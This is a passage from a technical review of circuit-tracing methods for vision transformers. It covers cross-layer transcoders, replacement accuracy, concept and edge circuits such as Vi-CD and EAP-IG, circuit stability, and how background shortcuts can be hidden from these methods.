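to the input of $t$ at the same token. Only $z_s$, the activation of $s$, depends on the image. If "blue" has the decoder vector $(2,0,1)$ and "sea" the encoder vector $(0.5,1,1)$, the fixed part is 2. "Blue" then contributes 6 on a photograph where its activation is 3, and 2 where its activation is 1.

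The non-linearity is now in the node instead of the edge. "Sea" becomes active only if the sum of its contributions exceeds a threshold, so "blue" may not be able to activate it alone, even with a strong connection. The formula also treats the normalisation before each block as a fixed rescaling.

Attention is a more serious complication. To trace information from token $i$ to token $j$ through a head, Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a fixed matrix, which determines what the head copies, by the attention weight, which changes with every input. In a supervised ViT, the class score comes from the CLS token and the sea is in the patches, so every path from the water to "waterbird" passes through at least one head. An auditor therefore can't determine how strong such a path is from the model's weights alone.

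A transcoder feature's weights are most informative close to the input. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector by the embedding of every word fragment in the vocabulary. Fragments such as "owsky" and "kowski" scored highest, so they could guess that the feature responds to Polish surnames before looking at any text that activated it. The same multiplication with a ViT's patch embedding matrix would give a small picture of the patch a feature responds to, but would leave out whatever the first attention block adds.

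Transcoder features seem about as interpretable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random features of each kind from one layer of a language model, without knowing which were which. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Networks often compute similar features in several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer then needs several nodes for one concept. According to Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, this duplication is one reason why graphs quickly grow to hundreds of nodes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed it in language models with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one:

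$$z^{l}=\phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\,x^{l}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\,l}=\sum_{l'=1}^{l}W_{\text{dec}}^{\,l'\to l}\,z^{l'}$$

Here $x^l$ is the input to the MLP block of layer $l$, $\hat y^{\,l}$ is the CLT's prediction of the block's output $y^l$, and $\phi$ sets weak activations to zero. All layers train together on the loss

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{l}\|\hat y^{\,l}-y^{l}\|^2+\lambda\sum_{l}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}\|\,z_i^{l}\big)$$

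where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}$ stands for all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ in layer $l$. The tanh levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs about $\lambda$ however strong it is. Including the length of the decoder vectors means that the CLT can't avoid the penalty by shrinking an activation and enlarging the vectors it multiplies. Versions that keep only the top $k$ features need no penalty.

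A CLT for 12 layers has 78 decoder matrices. Chen and colleagues chose a dictionary of 6,144 features per layer for vision transformers. At that size, the CLT has roughly 425 million weights, about five times as many as the image encoder it is used to explain.

### Does the stand-in classify like the original?

A trace made of transcoder features describes the original classifier only to the extent that those features can replace its MLP blocks. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested this on two sizes of CLIP. They trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with 12,288 features per layer and, in the top-$k$ versions, 128 active features per token.

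The CLTs matched the individual blocks' outputs well, mostly explaining 89 to 95% of the variance ($R^2$, averaged over layers). In the model with 32-pixel patches, $R^2$ was at least 0.96 in the first and last layers but fell to about 0.86 around layers 7 to 9. Human annotators also found SAE features hardest to interpret in the middle layers.

The harder test is to run the model with the CLT's outputs in place of the real ones. These are the percentage accuracies for the top-$k$ version that keeps only positive activations. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet-100 contains 100 of ImageNet's classes.

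| What the CLT replaces | CIFAR-100, B/32 | ImageNet-100, B/32 | CIFAR-100, B/16 | ImageNet-100, B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.65 | 80.42 | 65.97 | 84.34 |
| CLS token only, all 12 layers | 61.74 | 80.86 | 65.92 | 84.02 |
| All tokens, last 2 layers | 61.20 | 80.58 | 65.98 | 84.36 |
| All tokens, last 5 layers | 62.08 | 80.44 | 65.56 | 84.32 |
| All tokens, last 9 layers | 54.84 | 75.36 | 60.75 | 82.64 |
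| All tokens, all 12 layers | 51.12 | 68.90 | 58.82 | 80.94 |

Replacing the late layers, or only the CLS token, barely lowers accuracy, while replacing everything lowers it by 3 to 12 points. Accuracy also depends on how the CLT enforces sparsity. On ImageNet-100 with the B/16 model, full replacement gave 83.12% with learned thresholds, but only 70.78% with a version that also keeps strong negative activations.

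The good results in the upper rows are partly due to easy tests. When only the CLS token's MLP outputs change, every patch still goes through its original blocks, and the attention heads still bring the patches' information to the CLS token. Gandelsman and colleagues lost only about three points of accuracy when they replaced all the MLP blocks' direct contributions to the CLS token with averages, so a fairly accurate imitation of them should lose even less. In the last layer, the patches' MLP outputs can't reach the CLS token, so replacing them on CIFAR-100 left accuracy unchanged at 61.65%.

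Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in individual predictions that cancel out. On CIFAR-100 with the B/32 model, replacing the CLS token's MLP outputs in all layers changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, yet 10.4% of the images received a different label. Replacing the outputs for all the patches instead changed the label for 35.2%. For about a third of the images, a trace of the model with replaced patch outputs would explain a prediction that the original model didn't make.

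Chatzoudis and colleagues found that CLTs were no better as replacements than per-layer transcoders, which use one network per layer. With all tokens and layers replaced, per-layer transcoders did slightly better on CIFAR-100 (53.89% against 51.12%) and ImageNet-100 (70.10% against 68.90%). In language models, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs matched the original model's most likely next word more often than per-layer transcoders did. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer model matched it on 50% of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. For vision, smaller graphs are therefore a stronger reason to use CLTs than better imitation of the model.

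### Small errors that compound

A CLT can explain 90% of the variance in each layer and still lose ten points of accuracy because its errors can build up across layers. During training, it receives only activations from the original model. In the replacement test, its error in the first layer changes the input to the second, where it adds a new error. Attention spreads these errors between tokens, and the attention weights may also change because the heads compute them from the altered vectors. If each layer added an error of 0.1 and enlarged the incoming error by 10%, the total after 12 layers would be 2.14, compared with 1.2 if the errors only added up. In practice, errors may also partly cancel.

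An error in an early layer passes through more layers than an error in a later one, which fits the steep losses when replacement starts at layer 3 or earlier. Training for a good match in each layer therefore doesn't guarantee a good replacement. Draye and colleagues describe reconstruction error as a proxy for replacement quality, and report that optimising a replacement score directly gave unstable results.

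Ameisen and colleagues avoid this accumulation of errors with a local replacement model. They run the original model on an input and record the CLT's error at every token and layer. They then add each error back as a constant and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from that run. On that input, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original model exactly.

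The local model can match the original exactly on one input and still work differently. Suppose the CLT has no feature for ripples, so all the evidence from ripples is in the error nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the trace can't show what caused them. If an auditor sets "water" to zero in the local model, the error nodes stay constant and the evidence from ripples remains. In the original model, removing "water" would probably weaken that evidence too. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the two models' responses to such changes agree. In their language models, the responses mostly matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

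### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip

A CLT can also match every layer's output but misrepresent how the model produced it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model of logical operations whose mechanism is known. The CLT replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps.

In the gull example, the original model might use "hooked beak" in layer 2 to compute "bird's head" in layer 5, and use that to compute "seabird" in layer 8. A CLT feature for "hooked beak" can write to all later layers, so it could supply the outputs of layers 5 and 8 by itself. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three. The trace would have an edge from the beak straight to the prediction, so an auditor wouldn't learn that blocking "bird's head" would also change the result.

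An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site where Anthropic researchers publish interpretability work, argues that replacing a model one step at a time limits such differences. For example, a program that must match a sorting algorithm's memory after every step is probably running the same algorithm. But the article also gives constructed examples in which transcoders use a different mechanism from the model. The limit is presumably weaker for CLTs, because their features can supply the results of several later steps. Researchers can check for differences by also training a per-layer transcoder and seeing whether the two traces agree.

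The same problem applies to the layer scores in Chatzoudis and colleagues' study, which measure what share of a layer's reconstructed output comes from that layer and from each earlier one. For patches, most of the output comes from the layer itself. For the CLS token, it comes from many layers, which Chatzoudis and colleagues interpret as information accumulating over the depth of the network. But the real MLP block in the last layer computes its output only from its own input. A direct contribution from layer 2 to that output describes how the CLT divides up the prediction, and it could stand for a long chain of steps in the model.

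They tested the scores by removing layers' contributions to the last block. On ImageNet-100, removing the highest-scoring contribution reduced accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the top four gave 80.56%. On CIFAR-100, the two changes had nearly the same effect, reducing accuracy from 61.31% to 59.68% and 59.96%, respectively. These experiments confirm that some terms in the CLT's sum matter more than others, at least on ImageNet-100, but they don't test whether the original model has the same direct connections.

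### Circuits read from the weights

Chen and colleagues use the fixed part of the CLT to build what they call a global concept circuit, which is meant to describe the model's general habits. For features $s$ and $t$, they add up the decoder vectors $d_s^{\,l}$ that $s$ writes to the layers $l$ in between and multiply the sum by $e_t$, the encoder vector of $t$:

$$w_{s\to t}=e_t\cdot\sum_{l} d_s^{\,l}$$

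These raw weights are hard to use on their own. Many features share the same stream, so their directions overlap, and two that have nothing to do with each other can have a large weight by accident. Ameisen and colleagues had the same difficulty, called interference, in language models. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the share of cases in which both features are active:

$$\hat w_{s\to t}=P(a_s>0,\;a_t>0)\;w_{s\to t}$$

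Suppose the raw weight to "seabird" is 3 from "blue" and 5 from "brick wall". If "seabird" is active together with "blue" in 20% of cases and with "brick wall" in 1%, the new weights are 0.6 and 0.05.

The full graph is too large to read, so the method extracts the part for one class. It starts with the last-layer features most active on images of that class, adds the few earlier features most strongly connected to them, and repeats this backwards through the layers.

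To test the circuits, Chen and colleagues picked 50 ImageNet classes at random. For each class, they selected the ten earlier concepts with the largest global weights and replaced each concept's activations with their mean. They compared the effect on accuracy with the effects of ablating random concepts and of ablating the top concepts ranked by only one of the two factors.

| Model | No ablation | Random concepts | Raw weights only | Co-activation only | Both factors |
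|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Combining the factors finds more important concepts than either factor alone in all three models. The comparison with co-activation alone is more convincing than the one with random concepts, many of which were probably inactive on the class's images. The drop is much smaller for DINO (0.14) than for CLIP (0.38). Removing random concepts made CLIP more accurate, from 0.60 to 0.66, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. Like other node ablations, this test doesn't check the edges.

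Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their global graphs don't fully capture causal relations. This is because multiplying by co-activation removes accidental weights between concepts that rarely occur together, but leaves those between concepts that often do. If "wave" and "webbed feet" had overlapping directions and appeared together in most photographs of gulls, the edge between them would have a large weight even if neither affected the other. An auditor looking for shortcuts needs to separate the concepts in such pairs. The reweighted graph also depends on the photographs used to count co-activations, so replacing half of the sea photographs with photographs of car parks would change its edges even if the model stayed the same.

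They also say that CLTs mainly capture the MLP blocks and reflect attention only indirectly. If an attention head copies information about water into the CLS token, a CLT feature for water can become active there, but the global graph doesn't include the copying. The formula for $w_{s\to t}$ contains no attention matrix, so it treats a feature on a patch and a feature on the CLS token as directly connected, although the strength of the real connection depends on a head.

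Chen and colleagues also compared models by adding up the graph weights between each pair of layers. CLIP's connections were densest among the deep layers and DINO's between the shallow and middle layers, while the supervised ViT's were mostly between neighbouring layers. The researchers link these patterns to CLIP's ability to generalise and DINO's usefulness for tasks that label every part of an image. This interpretation is plausible but not well tested, because the comparison covers only three models, which differ in training data as well as objectives.

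### Circuits for one image

The second kind of graph, the instance concept circuit, explains a single prediction. Its edges come from attribution patching scores summed over all tokens. The method first keeps the concepts that account for most of the logit, then the edges that most influence them. In CLIP's circuit for a school bus, the concepts progress from colours to objects, much as in ViSAE's.

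Chen and colleagues compared these circuits with SAE circuits on 50 classes, using the same dictionary size and sparsity for both. The CLT circuits scored better on faithfulness and completeness in all three models and at every circuit size. For CLIP, the average advantage was 24.4% on faithfulness and 22.1% on completeness.

This is the best evidence so far that transcoders produce better traces of vision transformers than SAEs do, but the two kinds of circuit may not have been tested under equivalent conditions. If the SAEs read the residual stream, ablating the features outside the circuit removes most of what the stream contains. Ablating CLT features changes only the MLP outputs and leaves the attention heads in place. The faithfulness formula partly corrects for this difference by subtracting the empty circuit's score, but an SAE circuit would still have to account for nearly everything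 in the stream, rather than just what the MLP blocks contribute.

The gradients used to build instance circuits can include effects that pass through attention, so these circuits reflect attention better than the global ones do, though they have no nodes for attention heads.

### From fire to anger

Abstract words are a good test for concept traces because no part of an image simply looks like "angry". In *Metonymic Circuits*, Ding and colleagues propose that vision transformers recognise such concepts through metonymy, the use of one thing to stand for a related one. The models would rely on concrete cues associated with the concept, as people do when they read an icon of a burning face as anger.

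They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract words that people find easy to picture. A language model listed the concrete things visible in each icon, such as "fire" or "upset face". Human annotators found that on average 0.68 of 10 listed words were missing from the icon, compared with 8.36 when the list came from a different icon.

Ding and colleagues then trained a transcoder for each layer of CLIP and DINOv2 and traced 3,000 icons. To rank the features, they start with a value of 1 at the logit and pass it backwards along the positive edges in proportion to their weights. If the logit for "angry" receives 3 from "fire" and 1 from "upset face", "fire" gets 0.75 and "upset face" 0.25. If "fire" in turn receives equal amounts from "orange" and "pointed shape", each gets 0.375. They call this value MassFlow. It ignores negative edges, so a cue that suppresses a competing word doesn't count.

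In CLIP, most of the flow passed through the early and middle layers. Colours and simple shapes dominated throughout, but the share of objects, abstract ideas and text grew with depth. For icons with the word written on them, the flow took a different route, from shape features to text features. DINOv2, which learns without captions, showed this route much less. For an auditor, this is similar to the case of the sticker on the apple, because the model can read the answer instead of recognising the picture.

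Three annotators also judged 300 strong links between a concrete cue and an abstract word. Among the links where most annotators agreed, they found a specific relation in 74.6% and metonymy in 45.6%. They found any specific relation in only 22.9% of deliberately mismatched pairs.

The feature labels in these circuits should be read with some caution. A feature's label comes from the words that correlate with its activation across the icons, but the method drops every word that doesn't apply to the icon it is explaining. For example, a feature labeled "red" and "circle" is labeled only "red" when the icon has no circle. As with the explanations in *CoE*, this makes the path look more plausible whether or not redness activated the feature.

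The study's causal tests don't depend on the names. Adding strong noise to the features with the most flow reduced the probability of the right word. At the second-highest noise level, adding noise to the features that carried half of the flow made the right word about seven times less likely. The same amount of noise in an equal number of features outside the circuit had almost no effect. However, these control features weren't matched for activity, and about 95% of features are inactive on any one icon. Choosing only active features would have made the control stricter.

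A second experiment tested whether the circuit alone was enough to preserve the logit. Ding and colleagues kept the circuit, disturbed everything else, and then restored the other features in order of activation. Before any were restored, the circuit did no better than a random one. Restoring 3% of the outside features brought the logit back to 50% of its original value, and restoring 4% brought it to 98%. When they kept a random circuit instead, restoring the outside features hardly helped.

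So the circuit is necessary but far from sufficient, because the path from fire to anger works only when much of the model's other activity is in place. Ding and colleagues call the restored features a small complement, but if the 4% refers to all features outside the circuit, there are roughly 23,000 of them, compared with an average of 162 in the circuit. Since only about 5% of features are active on an icon, the restored features would include most of the active ones.

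These transcoders imitated the MLP blocks well. Replacing all 12 in CLIP lowered accuracy on the icons from 74.3% to 72.9%, and 90.2% of the predictions stayed the same. But the transcoders kept 1,024 features active per token, eight times as many as Chatzoudis and colleagues' top-$k$ CLTs and more than the 768 numbers in the vector they describe. The two studies used different images and versions of CLIP, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that close imitation currently requires many more active features than a person can read.

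Ding and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.066 to 0.075) between a cue's importance in the circuit and how strongly it was associated with the abstract word in CLIP's training captions. They conclude that co-occurrence in captions, such as "angry" appearing with "fire", can't adequately explain the circuits. However, the labels and MassFlow are both noisy, and noise in either would also weaken the correlation.

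### Six fingers in Gemma 3

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applied per-layer transcoders to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that answers questions about images. The model's image encoder, a vision transformer, turns the picture into 256 tokens, which a 34-layer language model processes together with the text. Yang and colleagues put their transcoders in the language model, so the traces start from the vision transformer's output.

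Features that combined how a thing looks with what it means appeared mostly from about layer 20. In a trace for a picture of Mars, features for planets activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither. When the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, the later features and the answer changed to Earth.

They also traced a well-known kind of mistake, in which the model answered that a hand with six fingers had five. The graph contained no feature for six objects, although the model has features for counting in other pictures. Instead, a path led from the image tokens to the answer through a feature that represents both the look of a hand and the number five. The model seems to have relied on what hands usually look like, much as a bird classifier might rely on water in the background.

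Yang and colleagues suspect that the image encoder represented the sixth finger too weakly, but they also consider that the language model may not have used that information. Their trace can't show which explanation is right because it doesn't include the encoder. People grouped and named the features by hand, and the researchers judged the interventions by inspection, without a faithfulness score. They also ran the interventions on the version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, so the original model might respond differently.

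## Tracing connections between attention heads and MLP blocks

Traces built from SAEs or transcoders depend on extra networks that only approximate the classifier. Researchers can avoid these networks by using the classifier's own attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and looking for the connections between them that a prediction depends on. Żukowska and colleagues do this for vision transformers with Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD).

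### A graph of 2,041 edges

A graph of heads and blocks has many edges because every block receives the outputs of all earlier ones. The graph for GPT-2 small, which has as many layers and heads as a ViT-B, has 32,491 edges according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). That count gives each head three separate inputs, two that determine where it attends and one that determines what it copies.

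To make the search computationally feasible, Vi-CD gives each attention block a single input node that all its heads share, though each head still has its own outgoing edges. This leaves 2,041 edges in a ViT-B, with 870 going into attention blocks, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the logits.

Merging the inputs doesn't change the model's computation, but it makes the graph coarser. Suppose a head in layer 4 detects stripes and only one head in layer 9 uses them. The graph would show an edge from the layer 4 head to the whole attention block of layer 9. As in the residual replacement model, each edge also covers all tokens at once, so the circuit doesn't show where in the image the stripes were.

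### Removing one edge at a time

Vi-CD tests an edge by replacing the activation it carries with the one it would carry if the object were missing from the image. The images come from ForAug, a dataset made by cutting the main object out of ImageNet photographs and inpainting the gap. For example, a photograph of a zebra on a savanna is paired with a version that shows only the savanna. For each class, Żukowska and colleagues use 128 photographs that the full model classifies correctly.

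With some edges in the circuit and the rest outside it, node $v$ receives

$$\text{input}_v=\sum_{u}\Big(i_{uv}\,r_u+(1-i_{uv})\,\tilde r_u\Big)$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. The vector $r_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, and $\tilde r_u$ is its output on the inpainted photograph.

The search adapts ACDC, a method that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed for language models:

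1. Start with every edge in the circuit.
2. Begin at the logits and work back towards the input. At each node, take one incoming edge out of the circuit.
3. If the target class's logit barely changes, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Test the next edge in the network as it now stands.

"Barely" means less than a threshold. The researchers set this threshold separately for each class, aiming for the sparsest circuits that kept accuracy above 80%. For the supervised ViT, the thresholds range from 0.016 to 0.072.

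Small losses can add up. If 1,800 removals each lowered the logit by 0.01, every one would pass, but the logit would fall by 18 in total. The threshold therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit, and the researchers have to check the finished circuit's accuracy.

Some evidence from language models suggests that this kind of search finds real mechanisms. For a task in which GPT-2 small completes a year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But Conmy and colleagues also report that the results are very sensitive to the metric and to the inputs that supply the replacement activations.

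### Estimating the edges with gradients

Testing 2,041 edges on 128 photographs takes at least 261,000 runs of the model for a single circuit. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. It applies the attribution patching formula to edges:

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(\tilde r_u-r_u)\cdot\nabla_v L$$

Here $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$, and the loss can simply be the negative of the target logit. As with single features, a flat gradient can hide a large effect. Hanna and colleagues therefore introduced EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two inputs:

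$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(\tilde r_u-r_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(\tilde x+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-\tilde x)\Big)$$

For the savanna photograph, this means fading the zebra in over $m$ steps. Five steps were enough in GPT-2 small. The improvement over EAP can be large. On a task that requires matching a verb to its subject, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained about 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored an essential edge from the input to the first MLP block too low.

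Żukowska and colleagues compared the three methods on a supervised ViT-B and on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. On the supervised ViT, Vi-CD's circuits classified images of their class almost perfectly with about 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total. EAP-IG needed roughly ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, whether it used 3, 5 or 10 steps. EAP did little better than removing edges at random. Vi-CD had a similar advantage on OpenCLIP.

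Redundancy may explain much of this gap. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed how circuit searches handle OR gates, where either of two inputs is enough. If two heads both send "stripes" to an MLP block and either signal is enough, the gradient scores for both edges are close to zero. A circuit made of the highest-scoring edges therefore leaves out both and loses the stripe signal. A search that tests edges one at a time removes the first edge but keeps the second, which has become indispensable.

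If so, Vi-CD's circuits are small partly because they leave out backup routes. Leaving them out is fine for reproducing the output but a drawback for an audit, because blocking the one route in the published circuit might not change the prediction.

The size of the advantage also depends on which methods are compared. In language models, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* found that EAP was better than ACDC at recovering known circuits. This doesn't contradict the Vi-CD comparison, which scored accuracy at a given circuit size rather than agreement with known circuits. Makou and colleagues also describe a method that learns which edges to keep by optimising them all together. On GPT-2, it found circuits with less than half as many edges as ACDC's or EAP's at equal faithfulness. The Vi-CD experiments don't include a method of this kind.

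### Would the circuit call everything a zebra?

Accuracy on the target class is as lenient a test here as it is for certified circuits. If the target class is zebra, a circuit that labels every image "zebra" would pass.

A less extreme failure is more likely. Suppose some edges lower the "zebra" logit when the image shows a tiger. The search removes these edges because they have little effect on photographs of zebras. The circuit may then label tigers as zebras without losing any accuracy in the test. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC tends to miss components that work against the right answer, even when those components are active on the test inputs.

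Unlike the faithfulness score, the accuracy figure also doesn't correct for how well an empty circuit would do. A circuit with no edges gives the model's answer to the inpainted photograph. If the model still predicted "zebra" for 30 of 100 savanna photographs with the zebra inpainted out, the empty circuit would have an accuracy of 30%.

A test with pairs of classes comes closer to what an auditor needs. Żukowska and colleagues extracted 20 circuits from OpenCLIP for each of the ten classes in Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Each circuit had an accuracy of at least 80%. For every pair of classes, they formed eight unions by merging circuits of one class with circuits of the other, and ran the unions on images of both classes. They report that the unions could classify the images without further training. If both classes had equally many images, a union with a constant answer would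 be right half the time, so success on this test is evidence that the unions don't always give the same answer.

But the test evaluates only the union of the two circuits, not each circuit alone. In a union for "tench" and "church", edges from the church circuit may stop the model from classifying a church as a tench, a mistake the tench circuit could still make alone. The classes are also easy to distinguish, since Imagenette contains a fish, a dog and eight kinds of objects and buildings, such as chain saws and golf balls. A stricter test would run each circuit alone on images of every other class, including similar classes, and compare its predictions with the full model's.

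The researchers also extracted circuits for pairs of classes, using equal numbers of images from both. Most edges in these circuits also appeared in the separate circuits for both classes, which suggests that the model tells two classes apart with the same connections it uses to recognise each one. However, they counted an edge as part of a class's circuit if it appeared in any run for that class. An edge with a 10% chance of selection has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs. This makes the classes look more alike than comparing two individual circuits would.

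### Corgis and revolvers

Żukowska and colleagues compare circuits by their Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis is more similar to the one for Cardigan corgis, a closely related breed, than to those for revolvers or tench. The revolver circuit is most similar to those for rifles and assault rifles.

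This is reassuring, because a search that returned arbitrary edges wouldn't group the classes by meaning. But it doesn't show that the corgi circuits are interchangeable. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuits for naming a capital's country and naming a thing's category, and found a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Running the Pembroke circuit on photographs of Cardigans would be more informative than counting shared edges.

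### Twenty circuits for the same class

Two circuits for the same class also differ. Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 images, and found Jaccard similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. At those similarities, two circuits of 200 edges share 150 to 178 edges, compared with about 20 for two random sets of that size.

Across the Imagenette classes, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for their class. This is compatible with the higher similarities if the percentage counts only edges that at least one run selected. Suppose every circuit contains the same 150 edges and adds 50 drawn at random from a pool of 285. Any two circuits then have a similarity of about 0.66, although the 150 stable edges are only about a third of all the edges that appear. An auditor who sees one circuit can expect most of its edges to reappear in other runs,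 but can't tell which ones from that circuit alone.

Edges from attention heads to later attention and MLP blocks were the least stable in both models, and most appeared in fewer than half of the runs. Stability rose steadily as the researchers increased the sample from 8 images to 128.

### Redundancy or noise?

Żukowska and colleagues think the differences arise because the model is redundant, with several partly overlapping routes to the same answer, and each run finds one of them. If so, it would be better to describe a distribution of plausible circuits than to look for the single correct one. In an appendix, they also mention randomness in the search, where a small difference in one choice can lead to larger ones later.

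Redundancy alone can't explain why runs return different circuits if the search always tests the edges in the same order. With two perfect substitutes, it would remove whichever it tested first and keep the other, so every run would return the same circuit. Something else must affect which edge the search keeps. In the logic-gate study by Chen and colleagues, it was ACDC's search order. In Vi-CD's stability test, it could be the sample of photographs.

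Sampling noise could also change the circuit, even if the model had no redundancy. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. If the same were true of photographs, the standard error would be about 18% of the mean for an average over 8 images and about 4% for 128. Edges with effects near the threshold would then enter or leave the circuit by chance, but less often in larger samples, as in the Vi-CD results.

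Another possibility is that the model uses different connections for different pictures of the same class. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for two groups of sentence templates in one grammar task shared almost no edges. The circuits for photographs of single zebras and of herds might differ similarly. The circuit found for the whole class would then depend on the proportion of each in the sample, and larger samples would give more consistent circuits because their proportions would vary less.

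Either redundancy or noise could explain why attention edges are unstable. One reason to suspect redundancy is that each layer has 12 heads, which may be able to replace one another, but only one MLP block. However, a single head probably also contributes less than a whole MLP block, which would put more of its edges near the threshold and make them more sensitive to noise.

One could test for redundancy directly by taking an edge found in only one of two circuits and the edge that seems to replace it in the other, then removing them from the full model. If removing either one hardly changes the logit but removing both lowers it a lot, the two are substitutes. Chen and colleagues do this more systematically by running the search in both directions, once removing activations and once restoring them, which exposes the OR gates. For ACDC circuits of 200 edges in GPT-2 small, two runs disagreed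 on four to seven fewer edges on average, depending on the task, when the search included both directions. Two Vi-CD circuits of that size disagree on 44 to 100 edges. The models and graphs are too different for a close comparison, but the difference suggests that simple OR gates may explain only a small part of the variation.

Better measurement can also reduce variation. EAP-IG gives the gradient at each step equal weight, even if the edge's activation changes only in the last step. Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step. The circuits they found from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Some of EAP-IG's instability therefore comes from the method rather than the model.

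Méloux and colleagues conclude that unstable circuits are consistent with there being no unique explanation, but don't prove it. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard similarity exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Vi-CD's circuits would mostly fall below that threshold, although its 20 runs used a different kind of resampling. Voting over many subsets of the images, as in certified circuits, can make the result much more stable. Anani and colleagues report overlaps above 0.95 between runs even for the ten least stable of 100 ImageNet classes. But a stable vote wouldn't explain why the individual runs differed, and repeating Vi-CD's search 1,000 times would take at least 261 million runs of the model per class.

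### Connections without names

The edges in a Vi-CD circuit, like the heads and blocks they connect, are labeled by location, not by concept, so an auditor can't tell whether an edge carries information about stripes, grass or a sticker. A head can also send different information along the same edge for different images, so an edge shared by two classes may serve a different purpose for each.

Żukowska and colleagues suggest that future work combine edges with an analysis of neurons. Another option would be to train an SAE on the outputs of the heads in the circuit and name the features that each head sends. This would bring back the error term and the uncertain names, but the auditor would have to deal with them only for the connections in the circuit.

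### The background cancels out

Vi-CD can miss a model's reliance on the background because both pictures in an inpainted pair have the same background. Suppose a model's "waterbird" score for the gull at sea is 12, with 6 points from the bird, 4 from the water and 2 from neither. Inpainting removes the bird and lowers the score to 6. The edges that carry information about the water have nearly the same activations in both pictures, so swapping those activations has almost no effect, and the search removes the edges. The remaining circuit contains only the bird's edges but still scores 12, because the water still contributes its 4 points through edges outside the circuit. The circuit therefore looks complete even though it omits the model's use of water as a shortcut.

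If the model relied on the water alone, its score would be the same with and without the gull. No edge would then pass the threshold, and an empty circuit would reproduce the prediction perfectly.

The method generally filters out reliance on the background, but background information can still appear in a circuit if the object changes how the model processes it, for example if a head attends to the water only when there is a bird in the picture. Żukowska and colleagues intend this filtering because they want circuits that describe how the model recognises the object, whereas an auditor looking for shortcuts needs circuits that show reliance on the background. The inpainted photographs are useful to the auditor even without a circuit. If the full model still predicts "waterbird" for many pictures of an empty sea, it is probably using the background.

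To trace that reliance through the network, the auditor would have to change the pairs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* advises researchers to keep in mind which properties a corrupted input changes, because patching can trace only those. Pairing the gull at sea with the same gull in a car park would cancel out the bird and leave the edges that carry information about the setting. Żukowska and colleagues use the same principle to study misleading text in CLIP, with pairs of images that differ only by an added word. In both cases, the auditor has to suspect a particular cue before making the pairs.

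## Using traces to find and remove shortcuts

If a trace of the gull photograph has a strong path from "water" to "waterbird", an auditor can remove "water" inside the network and check whether the model then makes fewer mistakes on waterbirds on land. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, edits of this kind mostly changed the behaviour of vision transformers as intended. The studies provide much less evidence about how often an auditor would overlook a shortcut or mistake a genuine part of an object for one.

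### Graffiti on freight cars

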